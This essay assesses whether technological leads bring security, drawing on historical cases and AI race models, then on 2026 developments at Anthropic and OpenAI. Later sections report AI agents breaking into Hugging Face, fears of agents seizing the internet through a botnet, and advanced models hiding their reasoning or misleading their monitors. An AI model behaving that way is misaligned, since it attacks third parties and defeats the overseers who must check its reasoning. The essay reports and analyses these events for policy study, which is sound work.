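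The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that to benefit from a military innovation, a country needs enough money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. He uses the aircraft carrier as an example. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, so its admirals saw the carrier mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The Americans and Japanese had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could attack on its own, as a floating airfield. But understanding the idea was not enough to adopt it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018).

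Cost and organisation also affect how fast an innovation spreads, and so how long the first country keeps its advantage. Stealth aircraft are expensive, complex and useless to civilians, so few countries have copied them. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them. By the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but the Prussian army was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly. Prussia kept this advantage until its rivals reorganised their own armies.

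Horowitz thinks AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon. If companies keep driving progress, and armies can use much the same software as shops and banks, military AI should spread fast and being first should matter less. If the most important military uses need secret research, or if computing costs exclude all but the richest countries, the leaders should keep more of their advantage. He was writing in 2018 about systems that do one task, and today's general models fit both scenarios. Only a few companies can afford to train the best ones, but anyone can download models that are some months behind.

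Horowitz's theory is easier to illustrate than to test, because researchers disagree about how to measure an organisation's flexibility. In his work on terrorist groups and suicide bombing, he treated older groups as more rigid. Two critics replied on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF that a group's size would be a better measure than its age. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying what a government should worry about than for predicting which country will gain the advantage.

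In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains more economic power than the one that invents it or dominates the newest industry. Such technologies are useful in many industries and take decades to have their full effect. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but Ding says the United States became the most productive economy because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use them.

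In an interview in ECIPE's *GEP Episode 110 Final Transcript* (2025), Ding said his book is about how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did, and is not a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. His answer concerns productivity over decades, so it is little help in predicting who would win a war in the next few years.

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND applied similar thinking to AI in 2025. According to Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the United States and China are in at least five races:

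- to invent the most capable AI
- to put it to use in armed forces and intelligence agencies
- to spread it through the economy without causing too much disruption
- to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards
- to cut corners on safety, a "race to the bottom" that both countries should avoid.

*The Real AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that the United States has a narrow lead in the race to invent AI but is in a weaker position in the other races, including the one to supply the world. American security agencies get new models late and buy them slowly, while the Chinese state can make companies work with its army. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and offers cheap, "good enough" systems to poorer countries that American investors neglect. The article notes that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, used the need to win the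 race to justify exporting advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The exports make sense as a way to win the race to supply the world, but they do little to help American companies invent better models.

Other analysts agree that China has a different aim from the United States. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. Chinese policymakers emphasize efficient models and getting people to use them more than their American counterparts do. McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argues that using AI at scale matters far more than having the most powerful model.

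It is less clear that China is winning at adoption. In a 2023 article, Ding argued that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so counts of patents and papers overstate its power. AI might also weaken all these theories. Navies took years to learn carrier warfare because people had to retrain and admirals had to change their minds. Very capable AI systems might do some of that work, by rewriting old software or training staff. But generals would still have to come to trust these systems, and factories would still take time to build.

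### Five leads

The theories suggest that a lead can end quickly, or bring its holder little while it lasts. Five well-known cases help to test this.

| Technology | Leader | How long the lead lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | 1945 to 1949, about four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb |
| Battleship armed only with big guns | Britain | 1906 to 1909, about three years | Other navies built or bought their own |
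| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 1970 to about 1975 | The Soviet Union deployed its own |
| Precision weapons, used on a large scale | United States | 1991 to about 2015 | Russia, China and others developed similar weapons |
| EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers | United States | About five years, until 2017 | Someone stole the tool and published it |

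### The American nuclear monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American monopoly on atomic bombs from July 16, 1945, when the United States tested its first, to August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The monopoly was shorter than Americans had expected. Experts had predicted a Soviet bomb around 1952, according to American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago*. Spies inside the American project helped the Soviets, probably saving them a year or two.

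The American lead in nuclear weapons was also weaker than it looked. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, warned that the country had no organisation able to assemble an atomic weapon at short notice. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that he considered this the nation's most significant atomic weakness. In 1947 Strategic Air Command, the part of the air force meant to drop the bombs, had only 22 aircraft that could carry them. Jacob Battle points out in a paper for West Point, the US military academy, that it had no access to the bombs themselves. The official count of the stockpile that year was 13 bombs. Horowitz thinks nuclear weapons may be an exception to his rule that use matters more than invention, because they are so destructive. But the United States still had the bomb for years before it had an organisation that could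 use it well.

The hardest test of the American nuclear monopoly came in Berlin. On June 24, 1948, the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, which many people took as a nuclear threat, although those particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviets kept up the blockade for almost 11 months. American and British aircraft broke it by flying in food and coal. By spring 1949 they delivered more on some days than had come by road, rail and water combined before the blockade, according to USAFE's *Last USAF flight of the Berlin Airlift*. Origins' *The Berlin Airlift* adds that West Berliners resisted Soviet offers of aid and that the Soviet zone needed goods from the West.

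The American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviets from blockading Berlin, and transport planes did more than bombers to end the blockade. But the monopoly may have limited Soviet escalation. The Soviets did not shoot down the transport planes, and before 1948 they had avoided challenging the United States directly outside the area they already dominated. Stalin had other reasons for caution, since the Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people in the war, so we cannot tell how much of his restraint was due to the bomb.

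The United States also could not use its atomic monopoly to reverse Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Mao's forces had almost won the Chinese civil war by the time the monopoly ended. Both superpowers then tried to gain an advantage by building hydrogen bombs, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes. The Americans tested a full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a bomb of comparable design three years later.

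### HMS Dreadnought

Early in the 20th century, British admirals learned that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning battleships that would carry only big guns. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, decided to build one first. HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while other battleships could fire four, and its turbine engines could sustain almost 21 knots. The first American ships of this type were not ready until early 1910, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016). Germany launched its first, the Nassau, in 1908, according to History Skills' *When steel giants ruled the waves*, and finished it the following year.

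The new ship made every older battleship obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. The National Interest's *Dreadnought* estimates that Britain's lead fell from 25 first-class battleships to one ship of the new class. The historian Lawrence Sandhaus argues that this gave Germany a chance to challenge the Royal Navy more seriously. Germany had decided to match the new type before Britain launched it.

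In 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, shocked his colleagues by asking for eight more of the expensive battleships modelled on HMS *Dreadnought*. He warned that Britain would otherwise have only 16 modern battleships to Germany's 13 by 1911, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*. Britain paid for the extra ships and entered the First World War in 1914 with 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. It stayed ahead mainly because it kept outbuilding Germany, which also had to pay for Europe's largest army. Britain's three-year head start with *Dreadnought* mattered much less, since by 1910 even Brazil had a more powerful battleship, bought from a British yard.

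Britain could have waited for another navy to build such a ship, which Fisher's defenders can reasonably argue would soon have happened anyway. *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution* (Ross, 2010) explains that the Royal Navy had long been deliberately conservative about design. It could let other countries try new ideas because British yards could build an improved copy faster than the inventor could build the original. The strategy that Britain gave up depends on industrial capacity, and China now has far more shipyards and factories than the United States, so in hardware it would suit China better.

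Historians still argue about what Fisher wanted. Arthur Marder, who wrote the classic account, thought Fisher was preparing to fight Germany, while Jon Sumida emphasises that Britain was running out of money for its navy. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that Fisher built the ship to show off technology that would eventually make battleships unnecessary. On this view, Fisher wanted submarines to guard the coast and fast, lightly armoured battlecruisers to protect trade around the world. The Royal Navy instead put the battlecruisers into its traditional line of battle, where their thin armour made them vulnerable, and three blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. This supports Horowitz, because the navy had the new ships but did not change how it fought.

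Britain's lead in battleships protected it from other battleships, and the German fleet never broke British control of the surface of the North Sea. But German submarines sank merchant ships throughout the First World War, and Britain imported more than half the calories its people ate. Admiral Fisher had warned in 1904 that within a few years submarines would make the English Channel too dangerous for any fleet.

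### Missiles with several warheads

In 1970 the United States deployed the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads and was the first missile that could aim each one at a different target. American planners wanted to cover more targets and to overwhelm any missile defence the Soviets might build. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled over the decade. The Soviet Union began deploying similar missiles around 1975, so the American lead lasted about five years.

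Putting several warheads on each missile changed what a country could gain by striking first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500, and the victim has 500 left. If each missile carries ten, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and still have 800. Jervis's second question about offence and defence is whether it is better to strike first, and more warheads per missile make striking first more attractive, which is more dangerous for both sides.

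Missiles with multiple warheads left the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union because Soviet missiles were bigger. The Soviets had 308 of their largest missile, which NATO called the SS-18, and each could carry ten warheads. Those roughly 3,000 warheads were enough to aim nearly three at each of the roughly 1,050 American silos. By the late 1970s, American officials feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser when the United States deployed multiple-warhead missiles, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through their implications more carefully.

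The danger was probably smaller than officials feared. A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft pointed out in 1983 that American submarines and bombers could still retaliate after an attack on the silos. Pavel Podvig, who studied Soviet documents for a 2008 article, found that the Soviet missiles had been less accurate than American intelligence believed. The fear nevertheless helped persuade the United States to build more weapons.

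Some Americans had wanted to avoid deploying missiles with multiple warheads. In April 1970, two months before the first Minuteman III entered service, the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge Nixon to propose a joint freeze on new strategic weapons. Opponents of a ban on multiple warheads argued that nobody could use satellites to count the warheads inside a Soviet missile, and that the Soviets might have gone ahead in secret. They may have been right, but the United States gained little from going first, because throughout those five years the Soviet Union already had enough missiles to destroy American cities in retaliation. Later agreements limited how many multiple-warhead missiles each side could have.

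### Precision weapons and the wars after 1991

The Gulf War is the best case for technological superiority. Iraq, which had one of the world's largest armies, occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing on January 17, 1991, and sent in ground forces on February 24, which drove the Iraqis out in about 100 hours. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, calculated in 1996 that the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in every 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its very successful 1967 war. Some forecasters had expected thousands of American deaths.

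The coalition had satellite navigation, stealth aircraft, night-vision equipment and bombs that could hit a particular building. Guided weapons made up only about 8% of the munitions its aircraft used, but they did much of the damage to bridges, bunkers and command posts. For more than 20 years, no rival used such weapons on a comparable scale. In 2015, Russia showed that the near-monopoly was over by firing long-range cruise missiles at targets in Syria.

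Biddle doubts that technology alone explains the coalition's victory in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi troops dug poor defensive positions and often failed to post lookouts, so the coalition could use its advanced weapons to exploit their mistakes. Some US Marines fought in tanks of a much older design and also had very few losses. He argues that superior technology is most effective against an unskilled enemy, and that the same weapons would have achieved less against an army that knew how to hide and disperse. He may underestimate how much the bombing had already weakened the Iraqis, but his argument is a good reason not to expect the same result against China.

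Even in the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition struggled to destroy mobile missile launchers. Iraq fired about 88 Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, mostly from such launchers. The US Air Force's official survey of the air campaign found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single one, despite many hundreds of missions to hunt them. Iraq was much weaker than China and the coalition controlled the sky, so the episode supports Fearon's view that finding and destroying a nuclear power's mobile missiles would be extremely hard, although sensors have improved a great deal since then.

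The American victory in the 1991 Gulf War also showed rivals what kind of war to prepare for. Chinese generals studied it closely, and in 1993 China changed its military strategy to prepare for local wars against a technologically advanced opponent. It has since built a large force of accurate missiles that could threaten American ships and bases in the western Pacific.

The United States kept its technological superiority in later wars but did not get the outcomes it wanted. It took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but nearly 4,500 American service members died in Iraq over the following years, many killed by homemade bombs. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in 2001 and fought them for 20 years, but the Taliban retook the country in August 2021. Precision weapons had not been enough in Vietnam either, where American aircraft first used laser-guided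 bombs in 1968 and North Vietnam won in 1975.

These failures fit a wider pattern. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, a political scientist, studied wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998 and found that the stronger side won about 71% of them, but the weaker side won 55% of those since 1950. He measured strength mainly by population and the size of armed forces, so his figures show the limits of power in general, not just of technology. He thinks the weaker side wins when it avoids the kind of fighting the stronger side is good at.

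Precision weapons are useful only against targets their users can find, and an army in tanks is much easier to find than guerrillas living among civilians. Superior AI might therefore help deter or defeat an invasion, including one of Taiwan, but help much less in governing a hostile population. China might also use precision weapons to keep American forces away from the island, so the attacker could benefit too.

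### EternalBlue

A government can also suffer from the weapons it invents. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, a tool that used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take control of a computer over a network, and kept the flaw secret. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and had collected extraordinarily valuable intelligence. Outsiders cannot check these claims, so the benefits of this lead are mostly unknown.

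The harm is better known. After the NSA learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which published a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers put the tool on the internet. On May 12 attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

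NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya could also steal passwords and use them to reach computers that already had Microsoft's patch, so it would have done some of this harm without EternalBlue.

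The NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier. The agency's defenders argue that spies need such tools and that foreign agencies keep flaws secret too. Many WannaCry victims also had two months to install the patch but didn't. But the organisations harmed by the leak had no say in the decision to keep the flaw secret, and many were in countries that the United States wanted to protect.

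A rival may not need a leak to get hold of such tools. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group, which other researchers had linked to China, had been using versions of other NSA tools since at least March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an American attack. Hackers can use a stolen program the same day, whereas engineers who steal the plans for a battleship still have to build it. For this reason, EternalBlue is probably the closest of the five cases to AI, although a stolen frontier model is no use without chips to run it.

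### Accidents with the leader's own weapons

EternalBlue harmed people because others stole it, but nuclear weapons have also endangered the country that built them without any theft or enemy action. In 1981 the US Defense Department listed 32 serious accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, including crashes, fires and lost bombs. None caused a nuclear explosion, but in 1966 a bomber collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the area.

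Critics think the official number is far too low. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained government documents for his book *Command and Control* (2013) that recorded at least 700 significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving about 1,250 weapons. Many were minor, such as a crew dropping a bomb while loading it, but Schlosser argues that the official list omits some dangerous ones. The list also includes accidents that could not have led to a nuclear explosion, because in the early years crews often carried bombs without their nuclear cores. Any total therefore depends on what counts as a serious accident.

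In the most alarming accident, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, on January 24, 1961. Three of its eight crew members died, and two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, fell to the ground. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through several of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the break-up could easily have closed the switch. A recovery team found the other bomb's switch in the armed position, but the crash had damaged it too badly to work.

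People still disagree about how close the accident came to a nuclear explosion. Designers included the switch to prevent an accidental explosion, and it worked. Jones replied that one simple switch was too little protection for bombs flown over American towns. The lack of nuclear explosions among the 32 accidents on the official list does not settle the question either. If each accident had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, the United States would still have had about a 19% chance of avoiding one in all 32.

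The Goldsboro bomber was in the air to strengthen deterrence. Strategic Air Command kept some nuclear-armed bombers flying so that a surprise Soviet attack could not destroy them all on the ground. This helped discourage an attack but made accidents more likely. The air force stopped these flights in 1968, after another B-52 crashed in Greenland and spread plutonium over the ice. By then it had long-range missiles that could do the same job. Danzig's argument that superiority is different from security fits this history well, although the accidents do not show that the United States would have been safer without nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union had them.

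### How far five cases can be trusted

A technological lead does not guarantee security. In each of the five cases, the leader remained exposed to something its lead could not prevent, such as submarines, guerrillas, or its own stolen software. The Gulf War shows that a lead can still be useful.

We cannot infer from these cases how often leads succeed. They are famous partly because something surprising or costly happened, and the leader was always Britain or the United States. Successful deterrence also leaves little evidence, so it is hard to establish whether the nuclear monopoly prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The cases also do not show what would have happened if the other side had been first. The United States began its bomb project because it feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb, and a German monopoly in 1945 would have been far worse than any outcome in these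 cases.

Larger samples avoid some of these problems, but they have produced conflicting results for nuclear weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the one with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001 to force concessions from an opponent, and found that countries with nuclear weapons were no more successful than countries without them. The studies cover different situations, so both could be right. A larger arsenal might help in a confrontation between nuclear powers even if having nuclear weapons doesn't make everyday threats more convincing.

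AI may also differ from all five technologies because it could speed up the research that improves it, which neither battleships nor the atomic bomb did. If an intelligence explosion gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, the record of leads that lasted three to five years would be a poor guide. Even then, the leader would have to turn its better models into working weapons and defences, a step that took the United States years with the atomic bomb.

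## Whether a leader uses its lead to make AI safer

A country that is ahead in AI could also use its lead to slow down. If its nearest rival is a year behind, a developer can spend months testing a new model, fixing the problems it finds and protecting the model from theft, and still finish first, which it couldn't do if the rival were only a week behind. Some people who worry mainly about accidents and loss of control therefore want a large American lead too, even if they don't want to use it against China.

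A company with a lead fairly obviously gives up less by being cautious, but it is much less clear that leaders do become more cautious, because they can also use the extra months to sell more or get further ahead.

### Amodei's argument since 2025

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made this argument repeatedly, and it has changed over time. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that democracies could use part of a clear lead to learn how to see what happens inside AI models before building truly powerful ones. He thought well-enforced export controls could give them a lead of a year or two.

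In January 2026, he argued again, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that withholding chips would hold China back for a few years and that democracies could use the delay to build more carefully. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his reasoning that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years.

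By June, after the release of Mythos, he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, in addition to restraint by companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He doubted that lawmakers would act in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

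In September, Amodei (2026) called outright for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He came to favor slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

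He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities, if developers used it for alignment research, could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
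- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also asked for chip restrictions and protection against theft and distillation, so that China could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models, and an expert agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching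 improvements in safety, though Amodei did not propose values for the thresholds.

In less than two years, he went from suggesting that democracies could use their lead to make AI safer to asking Congress to require companies to do so. His reason was that one company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public.

He also acknowledged that trying to lead for the sake of safety has a drawback, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". Suppose other companies would build a dangerous system in January 2029. A careful company could hurry, build it in July 2028 and test it for six months. The world would gain half a year to study the real system but lose half a year of preparation. If the other companies copied the careful one, they might also finish before January. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that time with a more capable model is worth more than time without one.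 That is a plausible judgement about research, but it doesn't follow from being ahead. A lead gained by slowing the rival down, as export controls are supposed to do, does not have this drawback.

### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful a leader can be and still win the race to build AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c − s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

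A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its hurried project succeeds. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

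*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because its payoff is zero if there is a disaster. If it chose a safety level above Δ/*e*, the follower would lower its own safety level and overtake it. So the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if the margin Δ is larger than the enmity *e*.

With a margin of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same margin and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would let the leader win. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win with just under 0.4, and would do so because letting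 the leader win would be worth only 0.35.

Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A policy that widened the lead but made the rival much more hostile could make the leader less safe. For example, if the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.45 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

The leader in this model uses its whole lead for safety, which most real leaders would not do. A company that wanted higher sales or a bigger lead would use less of it. The formula is therefore closer to an upper limit on a rational leader's caution than to a forecast. The model also fixes each team's capability in advance, so the follower cannot learn from the leader.

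### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nothing about anyone's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In their model, luck decides each team's capability, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

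| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **μ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **μ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own, because they can't tell whether they need to cut corners. In the bottom row, however, where the teams are less hostile, they are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. A leader that can see it is far ahead can be more careful, whereas one that knows only that its own capability is low will take risks that may be unnecessary.

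Real companies cannot choose to know nothing about each other's progress, because they publish test results and hire each other's staff. It is more useful to know what happens when a government or company reveals a little more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies this for states racing to use a dangerous military technology. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins, but here a small lead in performance can raise the probability of victory by a little or a lot. The paper calls a race more decisive when a small lead matters more, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

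This weakens the argument for a lead in the case where people value one most. Both countries would have the strongest reason to skip precautions if a few months' advantage in superintelligence would decide the whole competition, but they could take their time if it would bring only somewhat better software.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. So whether publishing a measure of the gap makes a race safer depends on what the measure shows. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would publish its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and hopes it will become the basis for common safety thresholds.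 Rivals could use the figures to agree on limits, but also to see how little they would have to speed up to overtake OpenAI.

A careful leader may not be enough to prevent a disaster, because the follower can cause one too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower may use it before catching up. If China were such a follower, American precautions would not protect Americans from a Chinese accident that spread.

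### Mythos

The best example of a company using its lead for safety is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to sell Mythos to everyone. The model could find and exploit software flaws that people had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorgan Chase, some of which were also its competitors. It also gave access to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and promised all these users up to $100 million worth of free use.

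The organisations with early access used it to repair Firefox and find thousands of flaws in critical software. But finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody has written a patch and users have installed it, and many victims of WannaCry had not installed the patch. The organisations that Anthropic left out, such as small hospitals and water companies, depended on their suppliers to pass on the benefit.

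The restricted release gave defenders perhaps four or five months. By August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, could break into well-protected systems without human help, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). OpenAI had not compared Astra with Mythos, so this does not show that it had caught up. But that same month Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, a similar tool that anyone could download.

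In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a similar opportunity, a "defender's window", or the limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before attackers widely have it. But Sam Altman disagrees with Anthropic about how to use that time. In August he said publicly that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available, because he did not think it a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". His objection has some merit, since a company that restricts access also decides who goes without protection. Still, if OpenAI had already been selling a model as good as Mythos in April, Anthropic could have protected nobody by holding its own back. A restricted release works only if the company is ahead of every other developer, domestic or foreign.

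Mythos is good evidence that a leader will sometimes delay sales for safety, but weaker evidence that it will delay development. Anthropic kept building more capable models while the partners repaired their software, and Amodei dates the sharp acceleration in AI progress to that summer.

### Slowdowns in 2026

Companies began to slow development itself in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Its new monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of noticing a possible problem, and it added about 20% to the computing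 cost of the activity it watched. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic followed in November, postponing the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Diario TI reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, planned to add more than 100 others, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had paused new frontier releases until it became better at detecting misuse.

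The companies gave something up by delaying, so the delays are better evidence than signatures on a letter. But the delays are short compared with the lead and with what Amodei says is needed. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China and about a ninth of the extra year he hoped for. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants Congress to require. According to Diario TI, he describes his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

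It is also unclear whether the lead caused the delays. American companies had been ahead of Chinese ones by seven months on average since 2023, and for most of that time they did not slow down. OpenAI stopped after its agents had attacked another company and Astra had alarmed its testers. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, but he had cited the Hugging Face attack two months earlier as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Fear seems to have prompted these decisions, though the lead probably made them easier.

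For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely. Some wanted to keep them for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

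Her sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is surely right, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Holding back a release keeps criminals from using a model, but it does little about loss of control if employees keep using the model every day, especially to build its successor. To reduce that danger, a leader has to use its extra time before or during training, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. But Elon Musk thinks that research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

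### Rivals at home

Companies in the leading country decide how careful to be, and they also compete with each other. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

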